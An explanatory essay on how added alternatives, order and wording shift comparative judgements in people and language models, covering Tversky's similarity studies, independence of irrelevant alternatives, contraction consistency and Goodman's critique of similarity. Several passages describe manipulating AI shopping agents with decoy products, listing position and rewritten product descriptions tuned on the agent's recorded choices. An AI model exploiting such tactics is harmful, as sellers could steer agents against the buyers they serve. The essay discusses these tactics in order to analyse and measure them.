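# How the alternatives and the wording of a question change AI models' comparative answers

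## What a comparative question asks and what can change around it

A comparative question is one whose answer ranks or relates two or more things: which of two countries is larger, which of three job offers is better, or which of several animals is most like a wolf. People often ask language models such questions, for example which supplier to pick or which of two essays deserves the higher mark. The answer can change when someone compares the same things but lists other options beside them, reorders the list, or words the question differently. Psychologists and economists studied these effects in people for decades before anyone looked for them in machines, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

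### The Austria experiment and the contrast model

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) asked Israeli college students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. One group of 35 chose among Sweden, Poland and Hungary; 49% picked Sweden, 15% Poland and 36% Hungary. For a second group of 35, Norway replaced Poland, and 14% picked Sweden, 26% Norway and 60% Hungary. Only the contrast set changed, meaning the other alternatives that appear together with the things being compared.

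The Austria item shows a larger effect than was typical. Sweden lost 35 points and Hungary gained 24, while the average change across all 20 matched items was 9 points. That average was still clearly different from zero (t = 3.65 with 19 degrees of freedom).

Tversky's explanation starts from a formula that he called the contrast model:

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

The left side is the similarity of object a to object b. A and B are the sets of features that a person calls to mind for a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B the features that only a has, and B−A the features that only b has. The function f assigns a weight, or salience, to any set of features. The nonnegative constants θ, α and β determine how much the shared features increase similarity and how much the features unique to each object reduce it.

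In this theory, a feature's salience depends on its intensity and its diagnosticity. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light or the familiarity of a name, stays fairly steady from one setting to the next. Diagnosticity is Tversky's term for how useful a feature is for sorting the items at hand into groups. In his example, the feature "real" can't sort a list of actual animals because they all have it. If a centaur and a mermaid are added, the feature divides the list, so its weight f increases and two real animals seem more alike.

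How people group Austria should also depend on the other countries in the set. Tversky asked separate groups of 25 students to split Austria, Sweden, Hungary and either Poland or Norway into two pairs. When the fourth country was Poland, 60% paired Austria with Sweden, but when it was Norway, 96% paired Austria with Hungary.

An example with invented weights shows how this affects the formula. Suppose Austria has two features, "not communist" and "central European". Sweden shares the first and adds "Scandinavian"; Hungary shares the second and adds "communist". Let θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5. With Poland in the set, politics splits the four countries evenly, so each political feature gets a weight of 3 and each regional feature a weight of 1. Austria's similarity to Sweden is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and its similarity to Hungary is 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2. (The scale has no natural zero, so a negative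 score only means "less similar".) If Norway replaces Poland, region splits the set evenly instead. Swapping the weights to reflect this also swaps the two scores, although no country's features have changed.

Much of this reversal could be vote-splitting. Norway resembles Sweden, so people who think Austria is rather Scandinavian have two candidates to divide their votes between in the second set. Pooling the Scandinavian votes leaves a drop of 9 points, from 49% in the first set (Sweden alone) to 40% in the second (Sweden and Norway together), or about three students in a group of 35. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tried to remove this confound in a replication by also having people rank the candidates.

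Tversky and Gati, in *Studies of Similarity*, had already run a version in which two groups of 33 students ranked the three candidates. The effect on the Austria item was much smaller in this version: Sweden's share of first places moved by 3.0 percentage points and Hungary's by 15.2. The average shift across all 20 items was 11 points. Because they counted only first places, vote-splitting could still have affected the results. They described their context effects as reliable but relatively small, and thought that a model of similarity without context was often adequate as a first approximation. Tversky also offered his axioms as a description of how people judge, not of how they ought to judge, so his data alone cannot show whether a changed answer is a mistake.

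### Similarity, preference and fact

How bad a changed answer looks depends on what kind of comparison it answers.

Questions about similarity usually don't state the respect, which is the feature or standard by which to compare. Tversky and Gati point out that East and West Germany could look very alike from a geographical or cultural viewpoint and very different from a political one. People who are asked only "how similar are they?" have to infer the respect from the context, including the other items on the page. A speaker can instead name the respect, as in "how similar are a pear and an apple with respect to taste?"

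Preference questions ask which option is better for someone, or which one the respondent would choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use a pair of investment portfolios. One has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The question includes every relevant number, but it has no correct answer until someone specifies an attitude to risk. We can still expect the respondent to be consistent. If it chooses the safer portfolio from the pair but switches to the riskier one because a third, useless portfolio is added, it is hard to say which attitude to risk it has.

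A factual comparison has a measurable answer. Sweden has a larger area than Hungary, whatever other countries are listed, so if a model's verdict changes, at least one of its two verdicts was wrong. Even if the verdict stays the same, the model's confidence in it can change, which is a separate problem for people who use the model's probabilities as a measure of confidence. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, state that for such uses the odds of the right answer against the most tempting wrong one should stay the same when someone adds another wrong option.

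These kinds of question can be hard to tell apart. "Which phone is better?" is a preference question, and "Which phone has the longer battery life?" is a factual one. But a buyer who cares only about battery life may ask the first and mean the second.

### The contrast set, the order and the wording

An experimenter can change the contrast set by adding an option, removing one, or replacing one, as in the Austria study. Items that are not possible answers can also affect a comparison. Tversky and Gati asked students to rate, on a 20-point scale, the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries such as Peru and Ecuador. Some lists held only American pairs or only European pairs, and others mixed the two. The same pairs scored 0.57 points higher on average in the mixed lists, where being American or European distinguished some countries from others.

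One sense of "order" is an option's place or label in a list. This should not affect the answer to a preference or factual question, and a tendency to favour an option because of it is called position bias. Buchanan and Foster test for this by offering the identical portfolio as both A and B and checking whether each label gets half the probability.

The other is direction, that is, which of the two things the question compares to which. In another of Tversky's studies, two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries, one group in each direction. The less prominent country came out as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round, by an average of 0.42 points on the 20-point scale. North Korea is more like China, on this pattern, than China is like North Korea. In the contrast model the gap between the two directions is

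s(a,b) − s(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)]

and it vanishes if the two objects are equally salient or if the task gives them equal attention (α = β). So a changed answer here may reflect the meaning of the sentence, which a changed answer after a reshuffled list of portfolios does not.

Framing is a change in how a comparison is worded that leaves the things compared and the facts unchanged. One example is asking which of two pairs is "more different" instead of "more similar". If these questions were exact opposites, the percentages choosing a given pair under the two wordings would add up to 100. Tversky gave each wording to a separate group of 30 students, over 20 items, and the sum averaged 113.5. In one item, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, and 70% judged them more different. Tversky suggests that people attend more to shared features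 when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference, and that a pair they know well has many of both.

These changes easily occur together in practice. Adding a third option makes the list longer and usually moves another option to a new position, so an experiment on the contrast set has to rotate the positions before anyone can attribute a change in the answer to the new option.

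### Attraction, compromise and similarity effects

Researchers studying consumer choice have named three patterns that can follow when a new option is added to a pair. Suppose a shop sells a £100 camera with a quality score of 60 and a £200 camera with a score of 80. Neither is better on both price and quality. The table shows what may happen to the £200 camera when the shop adds a third camera.

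| Third camera | How it relates to the first two | Effect on the £200 camera |
|---|---|---|
| £220, quality 75 | Dearer and worse than the £200 camera, but better in quality than the £100 one | Attraction effect: it gains share |
| £320, quality 95 | Turns the £200 camera into the middle option | Compromise effect: it gains share |
| £205, quality 81 | Nearly the same as the £200 camera | Similarity effect: it loses more share than the £100 one |

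The camera in the top row is a decoy, an added option that is clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone should buy it. The attraction effect occurs when adding the decoy increases the share of buyers who choose the option that is clearly better than it.

The £205 camera is a near-copy of the £200 camera, so the similarity effect predicts that adding it will reduce the £200 camera's share of choices. But the £205 camera is also slightly more extreme on both price and quality. This makes the £200 camera the middle option, so the compromise effect predicts that the £200 camera's share will rise. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues show that the conditions for these effects can overlap in this way, and they ask researchers to say whether they are claiming that an effect will occur or only that it can.

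These effects can be weak or strong. Suppose the £100 and £200 cameras each sell to half the customers, and that after the £320 model arrives the shares are 35%, 45% and 20%, in order of price. The middle camera has gained relative to the £100 camera, which is a weak compromise effect, but its own share has dropped. In a strong effect, its share would have risen above 50%, violating regularity, the condition that adding options to a set never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. The attraction effect in its original form is a strong effect.

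### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

All three effects are departures from one baseline. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that adding a further option leaves the odds between two existing options unchanged. Other conditions in economics share the name, so Davis-Stober and colleagues prefer to call this one the constant ratio rule. It follows from the choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Give each option x a positive strength v(x) that belongs to it alone. The probability of choosing a from a set is then its share of the total strength:

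P(a) = v(a) / (sum of v(x) over all options x in the set)

Divide P(a) by P(b) and the total cancels. What remains is v(a)/v(b), with no trace of the other options.

If P(A) = 0.60 and P(B) = 0.40, and a new option C is chosen with probability 0.20, Luce's rule implies that C draws from A and B in proportion to their probabilities. A falls to 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 and B falls to 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, so the odds of A over B stay at 1.5 to 1.

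Suppose instead that the result is 0.40 for A and 0.40 for B. C's whole share has come from A, and the odds of A against B are now even. The log-odds shift is a convenient measure of this departure. It is the change in the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), measured in nats. The logarithm was ln 1.5 = 0.405 before C was added and is ln 1 = 0 afterwards, so the shift is −0.405 nats. The shift is zero whenever C draws from A and B in proportion to their original shares, however much it takes in total. By the same arithmetic, exchanging Poland for Norway moved the log-odds of Sweden against Hungary by −1.76 nats.

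The effect of a given shift depends on the starting probabilities. A shift of −0.405 nats turns a favourite at 0.60 against 0.40 into a tie. If the probabilities start at 0.95 and 0.05, the same shift lowers the favourite only to about 0.93, a change that the winning answer alone would not reveal.

IIA is a demanding condition, and people can violate it without changing their preferences. Suppose a listener picks a Beethoven symphony half the time and a Debussy suite half the time. If a second recording of the same symphony is added, the listener will probably still pick Debussy half the time and each Beethoven recording a quarter of the time. IIA would require a third each. The log-odds of the original Beethoven recording against Debussy have dropped by 0.69 nats, even though the listener's taste hasn't changed.

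Davis-Stober and colleagues prove more generally that weak similarity and compromise effects, and reversals of the Austria type in which one set of three replaces another, can come from a population of people whose rankings never respond to what else is on offer. Strong effects, which are failures of regularity, cannot come from such a population, so they are much better evidence that the alternatives have changed the valuation itself.

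### Reading a model's probabilities

For a person, an experimenter has to estimate such probabilities from many choices. With a language model there is sometimes a shorter way. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

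P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / (sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j)

Here u_i is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which makes the output more varied as it rises. If the prompt ends with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens serve as the choice probabilities. The log-odds between them are (u_A − u_B)/τ, so at a temperature of 1 the log-odds shift is the change in u_A − u_B.

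Softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, with exp(u/τ) as the strength of each option, so a language model trivially satisfies IIA within a single prompt. But adding option C to a question changes the text that the model processes, which may change every score, including those of A and B. Buchanan and Foster stress that IIA can be tested only by comparing the gap between A and B across two prompts, one with C and one without.

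Reading scores directly requires access to the model's internals, which researchers have for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. For most commercial models, they instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, which is less precise. With 100 answers to each version of the question in the worked example above, the standard error of the log-odds shift is about 0.30 nats, so a true shift of −0.405 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 answers to each version, the standard error falls to about 0.10 nats.

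Either way, the probability is for a label in a particular position, so some of it may reflect position bias. Presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results removes any bias that favours one position by a constant amount. Buchanan and Foster liken a forced single-token reply to quick, associative judgement in people. A model that writes out its reasoning first could well distribute its answers differently.

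There are three competing views of what a shift in these probabilities, or in the verdict itself, means. On the first, the answer to a comparison should stay the same as long as the things compared and the standard do, so any shift is an error. On the second, comparisons are relative to the alternatives, which help determine what the question means, so an answer that never shifted would miss changes in that meaning. On the third, the model has no settled answer to report, and each prompt produces a verdict that did not exist before.

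## The case for holding comparative answers fixed

The case for fixed answers is easy to make for factual comparisons. The facts don't depend on which alternatives are listed, so accurate answers can't either.

This gives a tester who doesn't know the right answer a way to find a minimum error rate. Suppose a model has to rank the same two cities by population in 100 different lists, and it puts the first city higher in 80 of them and the second city higher in 20. Unless the cities are exactly equal, one of those verdicts is wrong, so the model has made at least 20 mistakes. (A model that gave the same verdict 100 times could still have been wrong every time.)

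Preference questions have no such fact behind them, and the argument there rests on what people do with the answers.

### Delegation and comparability

Buchanan and Foster start with someone who delegates decisions to a model. She can't specify in advance what she wants in every case, so the model's default settles whatever she left open. A model that reasons well about factual questions may still have no stable default. If its attitude to risk changes with the list of options, she can't discover that attitude by testing, since the model may treat risk differently when a broker lists five funds than it did when she tested it with two.

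People also store a model's scores and combine them later. A firm might ask on Monday about suppliers A and B, ask on Tuesday about B and C, and then rank all three. Luce's rule would justify this exactly. *Random Utility Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the relevant consequence as the product rule:

[P(A)/P(B) from the list A, B] × [P(B)/P(C) from the list B, C] = P(A)/P(C) from the list A, C

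If the model favours A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, it must favour A over C by 6 to 1, so the firm doesn't have to ask about A and C. But if the odds depend on the list, this calculation fails, and two users who entered different lists can't compare their results.

### Contraction consistency

The economist Amartya Sen's property α, or contraction consistency, states the basic requirement. Let Ch(S) be the options that an agent is willing to choose from a list S. Then:

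if x ∈ Ch(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ Ch(S)

If the agent would choose an option from a list, it must still be willing to choose that option no matter which of the other options are removed.

If an agent always names exactly one option, α alone guarantees that its choices fit a single ranking. We can build the ranking by asking the agent to choose from the full list, ranking that choice first, deleting it, and repeating until nothing remains. From any shorter list, the agent must then pick the highest-ranked option, by α, because it already picked that option from a longer list that contained all the others.

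Agents that would accept several options from a list need a second condition, γ. If an agent would choose an option from each of several lists, γ requires that it also choose that option from the combined list. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, credit Sen with showing that α and γ hold together exactly when a pairwise preference relation can explain the agent's choices.

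For choice probabilities, the counterpart of α is regularity, which means that removing options from a list never makes a remaining option less likely to be chosen. Dasgupta's *Contraction Consistent Stochastic Choice Correspondence* gives a general condition that covers both.

An agent that violates α is easy to exploit. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has to buy a year of cloud storage. Plan A costs £10,000 and its support desk replies within eight hours. Plan B costs £12,000 and replies within four. Plan C costs £12,500 and replies within five, so it is worse than B on both counts. The agent behaves as follows:

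| Plans on the list | Agent's choice |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| A and C | A |
| B and C | B |
| A, B and C | B |

The agent chooses B from all three plans but not from A and B alone, which violates α. The seller of B can therefore win the contract by advertising plan C, which it never has to supply. The firm pays £2,000 more than it would have without C on the list, and the seller can repeat the trick at every renewal. If the agent named one plan and satisfied α, adding C could change its choice only to C.

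*The Limits of Attraction* (2014), a study of consumer choice, notes that a set of options is easy to manipulate, although it doubts that the attraction effect has much practical significance. Software buyers may be more exposed than people because a seller can test product listings on them in advance. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran a buying agent through 200 trials per product category, with eight products in shuffled positions, and recorded how often the agent bought each. It then gave those market shares to a second model and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer. A seller could use the same method to tune a decoy.

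Platforms can also influence agents' choices through the order in which they list products. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) treats position and decoys as two of the ways platforms and sellers can exploit shopping agents. It cites a benchmark in which agents chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, propose measuring such influence in money. They take two matched products, add a sales cue to one, and raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. The price premium at that point measures the cue's influence. They caution that a large premium is not necessarily a mistake, because a cue such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" may carry real information. That reason does not apply to an added decoy that tells the buyer nothing about A or B.

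### What a money pump shows

Defenders of fixed answers often cite the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays to end up with something it already had. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but she prefers C to A because the pay gap between them is large enough to outweigh the prestige. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now holds her original contract and has lost $60.

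An agent that knows the whole series in advance can avoid this version. It can predict that once it holds B, it will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A minus a fee. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C.

The exploiter can respond by asking for the fee first. The agent may pay a small sum to keep A and receive no further offers. If it refuses, the exploiter will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses again, C in exchange for A. The agent reasons backwards. In the last round it would take C, because it prefers C to A. In the second round it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So in the first round it is choosing between B and A minus a small fee. It prefers A minus the fee and pays, although it could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

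This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences, but a cycle is a different fault from a violation of IIA. The purchasing agent in the table has no cycle. In pairs it prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so no series of pairwise swaps will bring it back to its starting point at a loss. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) note in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that IIA implies weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, an agent that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. An agent whose majority choices form a cycle therefore violates IIA, but an agent can violate IIA without a cycle. The distinction matters for current models because those that Buchanan and Foster tested were almost perfectly transitive but did much worse on IIA.

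A different argument about sequences does apply to violations of α. The essay *Rational choice* calls a pattern of choice irrational if some series of decisions can lead the agent to an outcome it would not have chosen from everything available at the start. For example, the purchasing agent would pick plan B from A, B and C. If a broker lets it either take C now or move on to a page offering A and B, it will end up with C or A, because it buys A if it moves on.

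The same construction works against any agent that names one option from each list and violates α. The broker puts the shorter list, from which the agent no longer chooses its favourite, behind one door and offers each remaining option separately. The essay denies that rationality always requires α. But in both of the α-violating patterns it defends, the agent would accept either of two options from the full list, so the defence isn't available to an agent that always gives a single answer.

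### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's rule is a stricter requirement than α, and reasonable choosers can violate it. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Daniel McFadden gave the best-known version. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical apart from its colour. Like the second Beethoven recording, the red bus should draw only on its near-copy. *Debreu's choice model* describes it as taking half the blue bus's riders and none of the car's. Luce's rule instead gives each option a third, which would mean that a third of drivers switched to the bus because a new colour was available.

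The product rule fails too. In an example that *Random Utility Models* attributes to Debreu, someone is equally likely to choose a trip to Rome or a trip to Paris, and is certain to choose Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone. The product rule implies that this person is also certain to choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome. But the odds stay about even, because a dollar decides between two identical trips but hardly matters when the cities are different. The firm that worked out odds of 6 to 1 for suppliers A and C could therefore have been wrong even if the model's preferences were steady.

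Adding a near-copy of an option can also change which answer is most common. If 60% of commuters prefer the bus and 40% prefer the car, adding the red bus can leave each bus with 30% and the car with 40%. The car is now the most common choice, although nobody has changed their mind. A tester who applied α to the most frequent answer would report an inconsistency that doesn't exist. A test of regularity would correctly find none, because no existing option's share has risen.

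*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same mistake can damage a model in training. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between responses, a reward model converts their choices into scores, and developers tune the language model towards high-scoring responses. The standard scoring formula assumes IIA. Xu and colleagues compared short GPT-3.5 answers with more informative GPT-4 answers. The reward model correctly scored the GPT-4 answers higher when each question offered one answer of each kind. But when each question offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher, even though a large majority of the annotators preferred GPT-4.

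The arithmetic is the same as for the buses. If 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4 answers and divide evenly among three of them, each wins about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. The same reversal would occur with any GPT-4 majority below 75%. The annotators' preferences never changed, but the scoring formula got the ranking wrong because it treated three near-copies as separate rivals.

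Voting theorists address this problem with a condition called independence of clones, which requires that adding near-copies of an option not change the outcome. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts it to RLHF by requiring the learned reward function to stay the same when near-copies are added. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, where someone might list the Chinese restaurant twice. It warns that some standard RLHF methods implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option ranked below it and badly violates independence of clones.

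Suppose five diners rank their restaurant options, and each option gets one point for every option a diner ranks below it. Three diners prefer the Indian restaurant to the Chinese one, so it wins by 3 points to 2. If the Chinese restaurant's ground floor and upper floor are then listed separately, and everyone slightly prefers the ground floor, the Indian restaurant gets 6 points, the ground floor 7 and the upper floor 2, so the minority's choice wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that AI responses, and even entire models, are easy to copy with small changes, so anyone who can add entries to such a contest could do this on purpose.

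It is still fair to expect steady odds between two answers when the possible answers exclude one another and the truth does not depend on which ones are listed. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 of being Australia's capital, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. If Melbourne is removed from the list, the ordinary rule for conditional probability raises the first two to 0.67 and 0.33, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1. The odds can reasonably change for a question like "Which of these cities is the largest?", because the answer depends on the list. Adding a city makes each of the others less likely to be the largest, and it may reduce one city's chance more than another's.

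### The same ordering under the same conditions

Even an agent with stable preferences can show a decoy effect. *Partially Dominant Choice* (Gerasimou, 2015) describes an agent whose preferences are fixed but who can't compare some options. The agent chooses an option if nothing on the list is better and at least one thing is worse. If it can't compare A and B, adding a decoy that is worse than B but not comparable with A therefore makes the agent choose B. This doesn't violate α if the agent would have accepted either A or B beforehand. But a seller can still exploit the agent, and one that reported "no preference between A and B" with and without the decoy would be harder to manipulate.

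The view also has to allow for cases where the list of options itself tells the agent something about how desirable they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* reports the reply that α was meant only for changes to the list that give the agent no new information of this kind. It adds that it is doubtful whether anyone can identify those changes without using a criterion much like α.

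An online discussion titled *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests avoiding this problem by describing every option to the agent before announcing which ones are available. For the purchasing agent, every prompt would describe plans A, B and C, and some would add that C has sold out. The agent would have the same information about the plans each time, so learning about C could not explain a switch between A and B.

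The respect in which the options are compared also has to stay fixed. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms, and he offered counterexamples to α on those grounds. Naming the respect supplies part of that outside reference. For example, "Which plan costs least over a year?" gives the agent an objective, and an answer that changed when plan C sold out would be hard to defend.

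On this view, a model should therefore put two things in the same order, or report the same tie, whenever it compares them in the same respect and with the same relevant information, though the odds of choosing one over the other needn't in general stay constant. If a buyer has specified the value of faster support, the purchasing agent should prefer A to B whether or not C is for sale, but the probability of each choice may change when someone adds a near-copy of one option.

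## The case for treating comparisons as relative to the alternatives

Defenders of fixed answers ask for the same ordering only when the options are compared in the same respect and with the same relevant information. Their opponents reply that a new set of alternatives often changes one or the other. It can change the respect in which the options are compared, so that the respondent is answering a different question, or it can give the respondent more information about the options while the question stays the same. The first argument is about meaning and the second is about information, so they justify different shifts in the answer.

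### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in his 1970 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that "a is similar to b" means very little until someone specifies in what respect (Goodman, 2020, French translation).

A natural proposal is that two things are more similar if they have more properties in common. Goodman's objection is that every pair of things has the same number. Treat a property as the class of things that have it, so that redness is the class of red things. In a world of three objects a, b and c, the pair a and b belongs together to exactly two classes, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The pair a and c also shares exactly two. In a world of n objects, each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of a class that contains the pair, so any pair shares

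2^(n−2)

classes. By this count two pears are no more alike than a pear and a submarine.

Most of those classes interest no one, so it seems better to weigh shared properties by their importance, which depends on who is comparing and why. A passer-by at an airport may sort the luggage by shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owners care about where it is going. Goodman also imagines a glass of water, a glass of hydrochloric acid and a glass of water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but for a thirsty person the two glasses of water are the similar ones.

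Even a single quality, such as pitch, can be ordered in more than one way. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but many listeners would hesitate to call the D more similar.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. Once someone supplies the frame, "the car is moving relative to the road" is a complete statement about motion. But specifying how two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant, since "the two cars are similar in being red" just means that both cars are red.

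If Goodman is right, there is no neutral way to ask simply how similar two things are. Even asking about them on their own puts them in a context, and so does testing people in a laboratory. He thought that measuring similarity in a laboratory partly creates the standard it appears to reveal. So in the Austria experiment, we can't treat the answers given with one set of countries as true and those given with the other as distorted.

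### How comparing things fixes the respect

Goodman's argument seems to allow similarity judgements to vary without limit. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that these judgements vary a great deal but deny that they vary arbitrarily. Goodman had called similarity a chameleon, and they propose "two yoked chameleons" instead, because each thing being compared influences which features people notice in the other. They argue that this process fixes, in a regular way, the respects in which people compare the two things.

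In one of their experiments, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Most of the sets contained an ambiguous drawing, B, such as a comb-like shape that had either three or four prongs, depending on whether the bit at the right-hand end counted as a prong. Twelve students saw B beside A, which clearly had three prongs, and the other twelve saw it beside C, which clearly had four. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing fitted the reading its partner suggested, and 4.86 fitted the opposite reading.

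Students also adopted the partner's reading when they listed differences, by 7.20 descriptions to 4.76, so they weren't doing it merely because they were looking for similarities. For example, students who saw B beside the four-pronged drawing often wrote that B's last prong was warped, which presupposes that B has four prongs. The pattern reversed for the four sets in which B was unambiguous, where students mostly mentioned features that distinguished B from its partner, by 19.25 descriptions to 6.25.

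In another experiment, which changed the contrast set, 63 students rated the similarity of pairs of words from 1 to 9. Each set had a standard word, such as "black", and two words to compare it with, such as "white" and "red". For some sets, students saw the pairs separately. For others, they saw all three words before rating either pair. In eight of the sets, one comparison word was the opposite of the standard and the other was from the same category.

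| Comparison | Average rating, pairs shown separately | Average rating, all three words shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard word and its opposite (8 sets) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard word and a word from its category (8 sets) | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Black and white | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Black and red | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Sunrise and sunset | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Sunrise and sunbeam | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Medin and colleagues suggest that black and white look like opposites when nothing else is present. Red draws attention to what they share, since both are monochrome and at an end of the grey scale. A duller explanation would be that people who see two comparisons together spread their ratings over more of the scale. But that would have widened the initial gap of half a point in favour of the category words. Instead the gap disappeared. (The opposites' small lead in the last column was not statistically significant.)

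These results are better evidence of regular shifts in ratings than of frequent changes in order. The order of the average ratings reversed in only two of the eight sets with opposites, and in only two of 30 further sets in which one of the two comparisons was metaphorical. Students rated skin as more similar to bark than to hair when they rated the pairs separately (6.6 against 4.7), but as slightly more similar to hair when they saw all three words (5.5 against 5.3). Medin and colleagues admit that they had not expected the exact pattern in the metaphorical sets. This experiment would be a poor defence of a model whose similarity rankings reversed with most changes of list.

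They also think that Goodman underrates statements that call two things similar without saying in what respect. Someone who hears that quaggas are similar to zebras will probably guess that quaggas have hooves, though they may be less sure about stripes. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but it explains why people make such statements. A speaker may want to suggest that two things share many properties, including some the speaker doesn't know about.

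### How a list supplies a comparison class

Words such as "tall" depend on context in a way that is easier to write down. Someone is tall only relative to a comparison class, a group that sets the standard:

"x is tall" is true when height(x) > d(C)

Here C is the comparison class and d(C) is the height that counts as tall for its members. Ben, at 175 cm, is tall for a jockey and short for a professional basketball player. If someone sends a list of jockeys that includes Ben and asks which of them are tall, the list is C. If they then add twenty basketball players to the list, the right answer may no longer include Ben, even though his height hasn't changed.

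Whether someone counts as tall can depend on who else is on the list. This gives only limited support to context-relative answers, because most comparative questions have a different form. "Ben is taller than Carl" is true when height(Ben) > height(Carl), and that condition doesn't include the comparison class C, so a new list can't change which of the two is taller.

"Good" is more flexible because it has no single scale. Suppose a shopper asks which of two knives on a list is better, a bread knife or a folding pocket knife. The pocket knife is the sensible answer if the other items are tents and camping stoves, but the bread knife is if they are saucepans and chopping boards. The other items change which qualities matter, so even the comparative "better" can reverse. But if the shopper asks which knife is better for slicing a loaf, the other items should not change the answer.

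Similarity behaves like "good". Suppose a quiz asks someone to rank the things on a list by how much they are like a lemon, and the list includes a lime and a canary. If the asker has fruit in mind, the lime should rank higher. If the asker has colour in mind, the canary should. The other items are evidence about which it is, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of that evidence:

P(respect | list) ∝ P(respect) × P(list | respect)

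Suppose that without a list, the respondent would put the chance of "fruit" at 0.7 and the chance of "colour" at 0.3. The list contains a daffodil and a school bus, which an asker interested in colour is ten times as likely to include as one interested in fruit. The odds of colour against fruit become 0.3 × 10 to 0.7 × 1, or 3 to 0.7, so the probability of colour is now about 0.81. This gives the respondent good reason to rank the canary above the lime, even though the daffodil and the bus provide no new information about either.

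### What a menu can tell the chooser

The second argument applies even when the question's meaning is fixed, because the options on offer can be evidence about one another. In Sen's example, a distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she accepts rather than go home. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she goes home. She chooses to go home when given the longer menu but not when given the shorter one, which also included that option, so she violates contraction consistency.

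With some invented numbers, we can see why this isn't a change of mind about what she likes.

1. She values tea with an ordinary host at 10, going home at 0, and tea with a host who hands out cocaine at −20.
2. Before hearing the full menu, she thinks there is a 5% chance that her host is of the cocaine-offering kind.
3. The expected value of tea is therefore 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5, which is better than 0, so she stays.
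4. The offer of cocaine raises the 5% to nearly 100%, and the expected value of tea drops to about −20.
5. Going home is now better, so she leaves.

Her values stay the same at every step, and only the probability changes. If she had known about the cocaine beforehand, she would have gone home in both cases.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells a similar story that R. Duncan Luce and the game theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1957. A diner orders fish from a menu that offers steak and fish. The waiter then says that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, which the menu left out by mistake, so the diner switches to steak. He likes a good steak best but doesn't trust a mediocre kitchen to cook one. In his experience only good restaurants serve snails, so hearing about them reassures him about the steak. A regular customer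 who already knew how good the kitchen was would have had no reason to switch.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these stories from cases in which the chooser learns nothing new from the menu but uses a criterion that refers to it. In another of Sen's examples, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple, because it would be rude to take the last apple. If there had been two apples, he would have learned nothing more about apples, but he would have taken one because doing so would have been polite.

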